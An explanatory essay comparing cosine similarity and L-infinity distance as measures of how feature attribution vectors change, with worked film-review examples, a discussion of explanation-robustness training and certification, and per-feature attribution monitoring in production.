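# Cosine Similarity and L-infinity Distance as Measures of Change Between Two Attribution Vectors

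## What an attribution shift is and how the two measures compute it

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. They give each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a table column, a signed number called its attribution. The attribution is positive if that part raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. Developers use attributions to debug models, and a doctor can use them to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

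An attribution shift is the change in attributions when the text, the model or the data changes. Judging whether an explanation is stable requires measuring this shift. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two attribution vectors point in the same direction, while L-infinity distance is the largest absolute change in any single attribution. The largest of several shifts by one measure may not be the largest by the other, even for a five-word sentence.

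### From a sentence to a vector

Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative, labels the review "Brilliant, funny, warm little film" positive. The attributions for the five words, in order, form the attribution vector E = (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1).

These numbers are invented, but they follow the format in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022). A sentence of n words gets a vector e₁, …, eₙ, where a positive eᵢ means that word i supported the prediction and a negative eᵢ means that it contradicted the prediction. The scores are meant to describe the model, and they need not match a reader's sense of which words matter. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation method gave "not" very little weight when explaining the prediction "positive" for "I am not unhappy".

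An attribution also needs something to compare the input with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly imagine the cause absent. Their method, Integrated Gradients, represents absence with a baseline input. For images the baseline can be a black picture. For text it is usually all zeros, because a network represents each word as a list of numbers (its embedding) and training tends to give unimportant words small ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions like this one and that studies should report them. Two attribution vectors need the same baseline, or part of the measured shift between them will come from the difference in baselines.

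The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input number changes, can miss that input's contribution on its own, because the output may have levelled off before the input reaches its actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a gradient-only method gives x no credit even though x alone changed the output.

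Integrated Gradients gets round this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline b to the input x. For input number i the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 (at the baseline) to 1 (at the input). In words: average the gradient over the path, then multiply by the distance travelled. In the example the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, which averages to 0.5, and 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1. That is exactly how much the output rose.

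This is no accident of the example. The attributions from Integrated Gradients always satisfy

IG₁(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = F(x) − F(b)

a property with the name completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness is what grounds the meaning of an attribution's size and sign. The scores for the film review add up to 1.6, so the model's output on the review is 1.6 higher than on the baseline, and "brilliant" accounts for half of the difference. An output that moves by 1.6 can't be a probability. It has to be the raw score that the classifier computes before it converts scores into probabilities, and every attribution in E carries the units of that raw score.

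The formula yields one attribution per embedding number, so a single word gets hundreds of them. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) add these up to get one score per token (a word or a piece of a word), which preserves completeness. The integral also has to be approximated by a finite sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the attributions roughly add up to the output difference, and to use more points if they don't.

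Some code also normalizes the attribution vector. For example, a sample notebook for TextAttack, a library for attacking language models, sums the attributions over the embedding dimensions and then divides the resulting vector by its norm. The scores then lose their units and no longer add up to the output difference. A vector and another half its size also become identical, so later comparisons cannot measure the difference between them. Interpreting a published shift therefore requires knowing whether the vectors were normalized this way.

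### Where the second vector comes from

An attribution shift is the change from a vector E to a vector E′, and people compute such pairs in at least four situations.

The case closest to the film review is a change to the text. Atmakuri and colleagues change "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical" to "a resplendent, high-spirited musical" and expect a robust explanation to stay the same, since neither the meaning nor the prediction has changed. They also try misspellings, other inflections of the same word, and deletions. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test with film-review sentences and paraphrases. Its attributions come from SHAP, which averages a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words.

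Both cosine similarity and the L-infinity distance compare vectors entry by entry, so entry i must stand for the same thing in both vectors for the comparison to make sense. Altering a text by a one-for-one synonym swap meets that condition, but a deletion leaves E′ one entry short, and a misspelling can split one word into several tokens. Ivankay and colleagues forbid insertions and deletions for this reason. Sakib and colleagues also compare different reviews that share a label, where the third word of one review has no natural counterpart in the other. A low similarity between such a pair is hard to interpret as instability.

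E′ can also come from a retrained model explaining the same text. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed. They kept copies of equivalent accuracy and texts that all copies classified the same way, then explained the predictions with a deterministic method, so any difference between the vectors had to come from the seed. The explanations nearly coincided when a single first name decided the class. But when only the absence of a name marked a class, the typical correlation between one model's explanation and the average of the others dropped to around 0.7, on a scale where random explanations would score about 0.

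Rerunning SHAP or LIME, another popular method, can change the attribution vector even when nothing else changes, because both estimate attributions by random sampling. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four tabular datasets. On two of the datasets SHAP's scores agreed across runs to decimal precision, and LIME's rankings were generally less stable than SHAP's. Integrated Gradients involves no sampling, so with a fixed model, baseline and number of steps, a second run should reproduce the first up to rounding.

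Finally, companies compare live data with training data. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* distinguishes skew, where a feature's attribution in production deviates from its attribution in the training data, from drift, where its attribution in production changes significantly over time. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* uses the example of a hypothetical college-admissions model with three features. Between training and live data, the attribution of the SAT score falls from 0.70 to 0.10, that of the grade average falls from 0.50 to 0.20, and that of class rank rises from 0.05 to 0.70. Each vector aggregates attributions over a dataset of many applicants, whereas the film-review vector describes a single sentence, but the arithmetic is the same.

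### The two formulas

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(E, E′) = (e₁e′₁ + … + eₙe′ₙ) / (‖E‖ × ‖E′‖), with ‖E‖ = √(e₁² + … + eₙ²)

The numerator multiplies each word's old and new scores and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine is undefined if either vector consists only of zeros. Vectors with a cosine of 1 may still differ in length, so Sakib and colleagues' description of this value as "identical vectors" is not quite right.

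The L-infinity distance, also known as the Chebyshev or maximum distance, takes the absolute change of each word's attribution and keeps the largest:

L∞(E, E′) = max over i of |eᵢ − e′ᵢ|

The L-infinity distance is 0 for identical vectors, has no upper limit, and has the same units as the attributions. *The gold standard of MLOps*, a post on a Google developer forum, applies the same formula to how often each category occurs in a dataset. If a category's share falls from 40% to 5% and no other share changes by more, the distance is 0.35.

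As a shift grows, cosine similarity falls and L-infinity distance rises, which causes problems when one threshold is used for both. Atmakuri and colleagues count an alteration as successful if its score exceeds a threshold θ, which suits a distance, but their search procedure stops once the similarity drops below θ. Cosine distance, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity, removes the problem because it also grows with the shift.

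Atmakuri and colleagues used both measures because, they wrote, cosine similarity "captures the overall shift of the attribution", whereas L-infinity "focuses on the most important word". Cosine similarity does measure overall shift, since every word's attribution enters the formula, although a change in the vector's length alone doesn't affect it. L-infinity is more accurately described as a "worst-word measure", because it selects the word whose attribution changed most, regardless of how large eᵢ was to begin with. That word may have been the least important one in the sentence.

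In the admissions example from AWS, the SAT score is the most important feature in training, and its attribution moves by 0.60. Class rank is the least important, but its attribution moves by 0.65, so the L-infinity distance is 0.65. The most important feature is therefore not always the one that changes most. The gloss confuses the two, which is an understandable slip. A word with a large attribution can fall further than a word with a small one, and in many cases the most important word will also be the most changed.

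Three possible changes to the film review's vector, E = (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), show how the two measures compare.

| Change | E′ | Cosine similarity | L-infinity distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: every score halves | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| B: only "brilliant" drops, to 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C: every word moves by 0.3, up or down | (0.5, 0.7, −0.1, 0.4, −0.2) | 0.75 | 0.30 |

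Change B is the easiest to compute by hand. The products of the old and new scores are 0.16, 0.16, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.38. The length of E is √0.86, about 0.927, and the length of E′ is √0.26, about 0.510. Dividing 0.38 by the product of these lengths gives a cosine similarity of about 0.80, which is an angle of about 37 degrees. Only one score changes, from 0.8 to 0.2, so the L-infinity distance is 0.60. The distance would also be 0.60 if "film" had risen from 0.1 to 0.7 and every other score had stayed the same.

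Cosine similarity ranks the shifts C, B, A from largest to smallest, while L-infinity distance ranks them B, A, C. Both measures rank B above A, but they disagree on every other pair. Change C, where "funny" overtakes "brilliant" and two words switch from supporting the prediction to opposing it, is the largest shift by cosine similarity and the smallest by L-infinity distance. Cosine similarity does not register change A at all, although by completeness the model's output fell from 1.6 to 0.8 above the baseline.

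### Two kinds of worst case

People often describe the L-infinity distance as a worst-case measure because it is the size of the largest change in any single word's attribution. It is easy to confuse this with the worst-case perturbation in research on explanations, which is the small change to the input that alters the explanation most. Finding that perturbation determines which second vector to compare with the first, while the L-infinity distance takes a maximum over the words in two vectors that are already given.

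The standard version of the latter is max-sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Writing E(x) for the attribution vector of input x, their definition is

max-sensitivity = max over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖E(y) − E(x)‖

That is, they consider every input y within a radius r of x, compute its attribution vector, and report the largest shift from x's attribution vector. By default, they measure the shift with Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), to which every feature contributes. The idea also works with other distances. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write the definition with an arbitrary distance and list cosine dissimilarity and rank correlations among the options.

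Suppose that changes A, B and C came from three different synonym swaps in the film review. The worst case is B by L-infinity distance (0.60) but C by cosine similarity (0.75), so a search for the most damaging synonym would return a different sentence depending on the measure.

Text has no natural radius r, since nothing lies halfway between "gorgeous" and "resplendent". Ivankay and colleagues instead take the maximum over synonym substitutions that keep the predicted class and replace no more than a set share of the words. Their definition does not specify the distance, which they derive from the Pearson correlation in their experiments. Atmakuri and colleagues search greedily for damaging alterations, generally changing at most 30% of the words. Their work therefore involves a worst case over perturbations whichever measure they apply, and also a worst case over words when they use L-infinity.

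The term "L-infinity" can also cause confusion because it is used to describe limits on changes to the input. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, has a max-sensitivity function that by default draws ten nearby inputs from an L-infinity ball of radius 0.02, so no input number moves by more than 0.02. The function then measures the change in the explanation with a different norm, built from a sum of squares. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) likewise uses L-infinity to limit how far an image may change, and measures the resulting attribution shift by Euclidean distance or cosine. A paper that mentions both L-infinity and attributions may therefore contain no L-infinity distance between attribution vectors. In Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, the user can supply the function that compares the two explanations,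 so the name "max-sensitivity" alone doesn't identify which measure produced a number.

A maximum over perturbations is also harder to compute than a maximum over words, which takes one pass through the vector. There are infinitely many possible inputs, or a very large number of rewrites, so a sample of ten or even two hundred can only underestimate the maximum. Wang and Kong compute an upper bound instead. If the attributions change linearly near the input, the Euclidean shift cannot exceed the Euclidean size of the perturbation times a constant computed from the attribution's gradient. In their tests on images, with more than 10 million attacks, the upper bounds effectively contained the shifts.

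Researchers disagree about whether to summarize the shifts across perturbations by their maximum. Subhash and colleagues object that a few isolated points can determine the maximum, and describe average-sensitivity, the mean shift over random perturbations, as the alternative. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) defends keeping the maximum alongside the average because one large deviation may matter a great deal in high-stakes settings. Either summary works with either measure. Across the three synonym swaps, L-infinity distance averages 0.43 with a worst case of 0.60, and cosine similarity averages 0.85 with a worst case of 0.75.

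## The case for cosine similarity

Defenders of cosine similarity argue that people read explanations to see how much each word counted relative to the others, so a measure of change should depend on the attribution vector's direction and ignore its length. For example, if "brilliant" scores 0.8 and "funny" scores 0.4, the first word counted twice as much as the second, and this remains true if both scores halve.

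### Why direction might be enough

People often see attributions as heat maps, and the software that draws a heat map first rescales the scores, typically to brightness values from 0 to 255. This rescaling removes any change in overall strength. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) builds on this point. Suppose a developer multiplies the weights in a network's last layer by 0.1. The raw scores for all classes shrink to a tenth, so the network still predicts the same class, and its gradients keep their directions. But the Euclidean distance between the gradients at two nearby inputs also shrinks to a tenth, making the explanation seem ten times more stable. The L-infinity distance would shrink by the same factor, while the cosine similarity would not change.

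This can happen in ordinary training too. In one of Joo and colleagues' small demonstration networks, a common training penalty brought two neighbouring gradients closer together mainly by making both shorter, but the cosine similarity between them stayed very low.

Cosine similarity is useful because the overall size of attributions can be irrelevant to a comparison. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regression models that tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models differed in regularisation, a penalty that pulls a model's coefficients towards zero. A heavier penalty generally makes attributions smaller, whatever the model has learned about particular genes, so Bensmail compared the models by cosine distance. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points in mean accuracy, yet ranked different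 genes highest. A raw distance would have combined this difference between genes with the general shrinkage.

Differences in scale also complicate comparisons between attribution methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of methods for explaining image classifiers, notes that their scores lie on vastly different scales, and converts every map to absolute values between 0 and 1 before evaluating it. Cosine similarity is unaffected by differences in scale, so *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) could use it to compare several methods directly with SHAP. If one method's scores were in the hundredths and another's in the tens, the L-infinity distance between them would mostly reflect the difference in scale.

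Cosine similarity also has the practical advantages of being bounded and differentiable. Because it changes smoothly with the scores, a training procedure can calculate how to adjust a model's weights to increase it. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) found that cosine distance worked better than Euclidean distance as a training objective, and put this down to mismatched scales. However, that experiment compared an image with its own attribution map, and pixel values and attributions need not share a scale, whereas two attribution vectors from one model usually do.

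The weak point is the premise that strength doesn't matter. When every score in the film review halved, the model's output had changed. Some people who use cosine similarity track size separately. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of language models, pairs it with a relative Euclidean distance, the length of the difference divided by the length of one of the vectors. Joo and colleagues add a Euclidean penalty to their cosine penalty for a different reason. A model's gradients could stay aligned throughout a small region but shrink towards its edge, then flip direction just outside it, which could make training unstable.

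The two penalties together did better than the Euclidean one alone in most of Joo and colleagues' tests. For a mid-sized image network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the average cosine similarity of gradients under random noise rose from 0.908 to 0.931. A cosine penalty could be expected to improve a cosine score, so their second test is more informative. They manipulated the explanation, restored an image's pixels in the order the manipulated explanation gave, and measured the network's average probability for the correct class, which rose from 43.3% to 48.9%.

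### The link to rankings

Wang and Kong make the most developed argument for cosine similarity in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022). They start from Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the scores. Tau is the number of word pairs that keep their order after the change, minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the order is unchanged and −1 if it is fully reversed.

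Tau was already the usual measure for attacks on image explanations, but a model can't be trained on it directly. Tau changes only when two scores swap order, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Wang and Kong wanted a smooth substitute, and argued that a distance such as L1, the sum of the absolute changes, is a poor one. They illustrated this with three attributions that are the same L1 distance from an original but have very different values of tau.

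The film review's vector, E = (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), can show the same thing. Each change below moves E by an L1 distance of 0.8. "Little" and "film" are tied in E, so tau covers the other nine pairs.

| Change | E′ | Cosine similarity | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every score halves | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Brilliant" and "funny" trade scores | (0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
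| "Funny" drops to 0.1 and the last three words rise | (0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Wang and Kong prove that a higher cosine similarity implies a higher *expected* tau. Their proof assumes that scores are non-negative and that a chain of simple steps connects the vectors being compared. Each step either swaps two scores or shrinks scores.

The swaps show why the two measures should move together. Suppose word i outscored word j before the change and trails it afterwards, so eᵢ > eⱼ but e′ᵢ < e′ⱼ. Exchange the two scores in E′. The length of E′ stays the same, and the numerator of the cosine formula grows by

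(eᵢ − eⱼ) × (e′ⱼ − e′ᵢ)

which is positive because both factors are. The cosine similarity therefore rises. The exchange also puts the pair back in its original order, and it can't disturb more pairs than it repairs, so tau rises as well.

Shrinking, however, can change the angle without changing the order, which is one reason the result holds on average but is not guaranteed for a particular pair of vectors. The last two rows of the table are an exception to the pattern, even though all their scores are positive. Of the two, the third change has the higher cosine similarity (0.90 against 0.81) but a much lower tau. It leaves the large score of "brilliant" unchanged and reorders the small scores, which barely affect the cosine but count fully in tau.

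The chain assumption is also hard to check. In simulations with low-dimensional vectors, Wang and Kong found a suitable chain at least 80% of the time. But even the smallest images in their experiments have 784 pixels, and we can infer little about vectors of that size from the simulations.

### Training on the cosine

Wang and Kong turned the theorem into a training method. For each training image they take a perturbed copy, compute Integrated Gradients for both, and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

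penalty = λ × (1 − cos(E, E′))

where λ sets the weight given to the cosine distance.

They tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In each case they added the penalty to an existing method for making predictions robust, such as plain adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images, or TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against consistency on perturbed ones. The table gives Kendall's tau between the original attributions and those after an attack on the explanation.

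| Dataset and base method | Tau without the penalty | Tau with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, TRADES | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.690 | 0.694 |
| MNIST, plain adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The gains in the first two rows are large. The CIFAR-10 row shows almost no gain, and a rival method based on L1 distance also reached 0.690 there. The last row shows a small fall, so the penalty doesn't help with every base method.

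These results establish that a cosine penalty can protect rankings, but figures in a later paper make it doubtful that it does so by keeping the angle small. In 2023 Wang and Kong reported tau and the average angle between original and attacked attributions for six kinds of robust model. On MNIST, the model trained with TRADES and the cosine penalty had the highest tau of the six, 0.45, but also the widest average angle, 17.6 degrees. A model trained with a Pearson correlation penalty had a tau of 0.38 and an average angle of 11.3 degrees.

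If tau and cosine similarity rose together, ranking the six models from highest to lowest tau would give roughly the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest angle. The rank correlations calculated from the published figures are −0.26 on MNIST, 0.26 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.31 on CIFAR-10. Wang and Kong nevertheless conclude that the experiments confirm the link, because they compare tau with the theoretical upper bound on the angle, where the corresponding correlations are 0.77, 1.00 and 0.71. The bound is useful for judging the worst that an attack could do, but computing the cosine similarity of two actual attribution vectors gives a measured angle. The mismatch is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the link, because there are only six models per dataset and the tau values repeat the 2022 figures, so they may come from attacks of a different strength.

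Because cosine similarity was compared with L1 distance, only part of the argument for it applies against L-infinity distance. The three-attribution picture extends to L-infinity distance, which doesn't determine the ranking either. In the first two rows of the film-review table, the L-infinity distance is 0.40 both times, while tau falls from 1.00 to 0.78. But the training experiments don't show how a penalty on the largest change would perform. Differentiability doesn't settle the choice either, since L-infinity distance has a usable gradient almost everywhere, although the gradient passes through only one word at a time.

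Besides cosine similarity, another possible replacement for tau is the expected gap between two features' scores when the input varies slightly, which *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) uses. A wide gap makes it hard for the two features to swap ranks, so this method targets the ordering more directly than an angle does. To save computation, it protects only the gaps between the top few features and the rest.

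Matching tau may also be the wrong goal. Wang and Kong favour cosine similarity because it follows the ranking, but *Faking feature importance* (2022) recommends it over rank-based methods for nearly the opposite reason. Small changes in scores can reorder features, and a rank measure may then register a large shift where cosine similarity hardly changes. This second reason seems better for short texts, where several words often have nearly equal scores and their order is partly accidental.

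### Signed scores

Wang and Kong take absolute values before comparing attributions. This loses little when identifying which pixels of a digit the network used, but in text the sign is often essential to the explanation. If the attribution for "funny" in a film review changes from 0.4 to −0.4 and those for the other words do not change, the cosine similarity of the signed vectors is 0.63. Taking absolute values hides the reversal and gives a similarity of 1.00.

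The swap argument also holds for signed scores, because its algebra doesn't assume that scores are positive. The wider link to tau is less reliable. If the scores of three words change from (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (−0.1, −0.2, −0.3), their order stays the same, so tau is 1. But all three words now oppose the prediction they used to support, and the cosine similarity is −0.71. This can't happen with non-negative vectors, because their cosine similarity is never below 0.

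It would be hard to argue that tau gives the better answer here. The example removes the theorem's support for cosine similarity on text, but it gives another reason to use the measure, because the angle between signed vectors reflects sign reversals that a ranking can miss. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) rejects cosine similarity, partly because unrelated vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles. It therefore has to handle signs separately, by counting how many features switch between positive and negative and dropping explanation methods that exceed 15% before computing Kendall's tau.

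Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, applied cosine similarity to signed word scores from language models that turn building regulations into computer code. To score a word, they deleted it from the regulation and measured how much the log-probability of the correct code fell, so a word that hindered the model got a negative score. They compared three ways of fine-tuning the same model on 79 regulations: full fine-tuning, which updates all parameters; LoRA, which trains only a small number; and QLoRA, which also stores the model at lower precision. The average cosine similarity between LoRA and QLoRA scores was 0.451. It was significantly lower between full fine-tuning and either LoRA (0.293) or QLoRA (0.288).

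Shi and colleagues interpret a strongly negative value as opposite patterns, which is sound, and a value near 0 as attention to unrelated words. But two models can also score 0 when they rely on exactly the same words. For example, the vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. With an average of 0.29, the models could therefore still largely agree about which words matter but disagree about what those words do.

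Their study also shows that cosine similarity leaves out the strength of attributions. On a regulation about discharge pipes, all three models singled out phrases such as "vertical bends", but the QLoRA model gave them lower scores. Shi and colleagues took the other two models' higher scores as a sign of more decisive prioritisation. They had to get that interpretation by looking at the coloured text, because it relies on strength.

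### Pearson correlation

Pearson correlation is a close relative of cosine similarity, and Ivankay and colleagues used it for text. It is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after subtracting each vector's own mean:

r(E, E′) = cos(E − m, E′ − m′)

where m and m′ are the mean scores. Pearson correlation thus ignores both a change of scale and a constant added to every word. If the scores average zero, it equals cosine similarity.

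Wang and Kong call Pearson correlation unstable when scores vary little. Subtracting the mean then leaves two very short vectors, and tiny errors determine their direction. For example, most readers would call (0.50, 0.51, 0.49) and (0.50, 0.49, 0.51) the same explanation, because both give three words about equal weight. Their cosine similarity is above 0.999, but their Pearson correlation is −1.

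The choice between cosine similarity and Pearson correlation can matter even when scores vary a lot. By cosine similarity, change C to the film review (every word moves by 0.3) was a larger shift than change B (only "brilliant" drops). Pearson correlation reverses the order, at 0.57 for C and 0.42 for B. It subtracts the mean, which makes the drop in the one outstanding word more prominent. Subtracting the mean also shifts the zero point that separates support from opposition, so a positive score can become negative. This is a good reason to prefer plain cosine similarity for signed text attributions, where zero means "no effect". *Does Explainability Transfer?* rescales scores to a range of 0 to 1, which also moves the zero point and so changes the cosine similarity but not the Pearson correlation.

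### Later theory and alternatives

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, went on to seek a guarantee. They average the attributions over random points in a ball around the input. Two nearby inputs have overlapping balls, so most of the average is common to both and the attribution can't move far. If h is the averaged attribution and c the furthest it can move, they give the lowest possible cosine similarity as

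‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + c²)

This formula treats a movement at right angles to h as the worst case, but one that leans slightly backwards turns the vector further. If c is half the length of h, the true minimum cosine similarity is 0.87, while the formula gives 0.89, so the guarantee looks slightly too strong. The corresponding formula in the 2023 paper doesn't have this problem.

The 2024 experiments also support the training penalty. Under attack, tau for Integrated Gradients was 0.78 with the penalty, compared with 0.50 for TRADES and 0.51 for an L1-based method. Averaging, which comes with the cosine guarantee, was less useful for rankings. It raised tau from 0.17 to 0.38 for an ordinary model but lowered it for all three robust models, to 0.76, 0.45 and 0.45.

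More recent work on robustness has not settled on cosine similarity. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) calls an attribution method robust if its scores stay close in Euclidean distance on inputs that produce similar outputs. Because the output is nearly constant, a large change in overall attribution strength would be unexpected, so there is less reason to ignore it. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies whether each pixel's place among the most important ones is safe from small perturbations, rather than reducing the whole vector to a single number. It abstains on pixels where it can't certify an answer. A high cosine similarity doesn't provide this guarantee for any individual pixel or word.

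## The case for the L-infinity distance

People who act on an explanation often act on a single entry in it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant, Alice, whom a credit-risk classifier rejects. SHAP attributes the rejection mainly to her credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. When the same pipeline runs again on the same model and application, the top three features are her savings, her checking account and her credit history. Suppose Alice responds to the first explanation by asking for a shorter loan. The explanation helped her only if the score for loan length was sound, even if the scores for the other features were stable.

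Readers rely on different words in an explanation, and whoever tests it rarely knows which ones, so tracking a single word is not enough. The L-infinity distance is useful here because it measures the largest change in any word's attribution. If that change is tolerable, so is the change for whichever word a reader relies on.

### A promise about every word

Setting a limit ε on the L-infinity distance is the same as setting it on every word separately:

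L∞(E, E′) ≤ ε exactly when |eᵢ − e′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

In the film review, where E = (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), a limit of ε = 0.15 keeps the score for "brilliant" between 0.65 and 0.95. "Funny" and "warm" still support the prediction, because any word whose score is larger than ε keeps its sign. "Little" and "film" could turn slightly negative. The limit also keeps the top word on top if it leads by a wide enough margin.

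In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) let an input vary within a small box and look at the highest and lowest values that the gradient for each feature can take. They define the explanation as robust if the gap between these values is no more than a tolerance δᵢ for every feature i. When all the tolerances are equal, this amounts to a limit on the L-infinity distance between any two gradients from inputs in the box.

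The method finds the gaps by passing whole intervals of numbers forwards and then backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes. The resulting range for a feature may be wider than necessary, but no input in the box can produce a gradient outside it. This guarantee covers plain gradients, and extending it to Integrated Gradients would require bounding the gradients all along the path from the baseline.

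Wicker and colleagues then use mean squared error, an overall measure, to decide whether an attack could succeed. They can do this because limits on every feature imply a limit on the average. A limit on the average constrains each feature much less. For example, a mean squared change of 0.01 over 100 features allows one feature to change by 1 while the rest stay the same.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) gives a different per-feature guarantee by computing lower and upper bounds on each feature's exact Shapley value, which SHAP usually estimates by sampling. The method sorts the combinations of other features into blocks, bounds the feature's contribution within each block and adds up the weighted bounds. These bounds apply to one input at a time, but the bounds for two inputs can be combined to find the most that each feature's Shapley value could have changed between them. The largest of these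 possible changes is an upper bound on the L-infinity distance.

### A number with units

Because the attributions satisfy completeness, an L-infinity distance of 0.6 means that one word's contribution to the model's output changed by 0.6 and no other word's changed by more. If the film classifier's raw score is the logarithm of the odds that the review is positive, as in logistic regression, lowering the score by 0.6 multiplies those odds by about 0.55. A cosine similarity of 0.80 can't be converted into a change in the model's output in this way.

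However, the output may not have changed by 0.6. With a fixed baseline, the changes in all the words' attributions add up to the change in the output, so gains for other words can offset one word's loss.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that companies should monitor their data as well as their models, because errors in the data can wipe out the benefits of a fast and accurate model. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, Google's product teams struggled to understand what cosine similarity and KL divergence (another overall measure) meant, so they struggled to set alert thresholds. Google settled on a measure that people can interpret, the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any single value.

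Those teams compared distributions of input data, where most people have a feel for a change of five percentage points. Raw-score attributions are less familiar, so the advantage is probably smaller for them. But the advantage applies again when the output is a probability, as in Hwang and colleagues' definition of attributions for classifiers, because a distance of 0.05 then means that the largest change in any feature's contribution was five percentage points.

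### Dilution in long texts

Cosine similarity becomes less sensitive to a change in a single word's attribution as the text gets longer. If one word's attribution flips from 0.8 to −0.8 while every other word's stays at 0.1, the cosine similarity between the two vectors approaches 1 as the number of words grows.

| Words in the text | Flipped word's share of ‖E‖² | Cosine similarity | L-infinity distance |
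| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 88% | −0.75 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.88 | 1.6 |

The same word goes wrong by the same amount each time. Flipping a score leaves the length of the vector unchanged, so for a flipped score w the formula reduces to

cos(E, E′) = 1 − 2w² / ‖E‖²

and every added word makes ‖E‖² larger. At about 2,500 words the similarity passes 0.95, which many people would take as a sign of a stable explanation.

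A defender of cosine similarity could fairly object that this example was chosen to favor the L-infinity distance. In the longest text, the other 999 words together contribute 99.9 to the output and the flip takes away only 1.6, so perhaps such a small part of the explanation should have little effect on the measure. The dilution also depends on the other words keeping their scores as the text grows. If they shared a fixed total of 0.9, as in the 10-word text, each of the 999 would score about 0.0009 and the cosine similarity would be close to −1.

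The example works if some of the other scores are negative. If 500 of the other words score 0.1 and 499 score −0.1, the cosine similarity is still 0.88, because the unchanged scores enter it only as squares. But the attributions add up to 0.9 before the flip and −0.7 after it, so one word has moved the output from above the baseline to below it. Dilution is therefore a real danger in long texts where many modest scores largely cancel out, but much less of one where they all have the same sign.

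### Per-feature alerts at Google

Some companies already monitor deployed models one feature at a time. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an incident at Google in October 2019. Claudiu Gruia, an engineer working on models that recommend content to billions of users, received an alert that one feature had lost importance, and the model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. The feature came from another team, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing from many examples. Gruia quickly retrained the model, two other features rose in importance to make up for the lost one, and the drop in quality disappeared.

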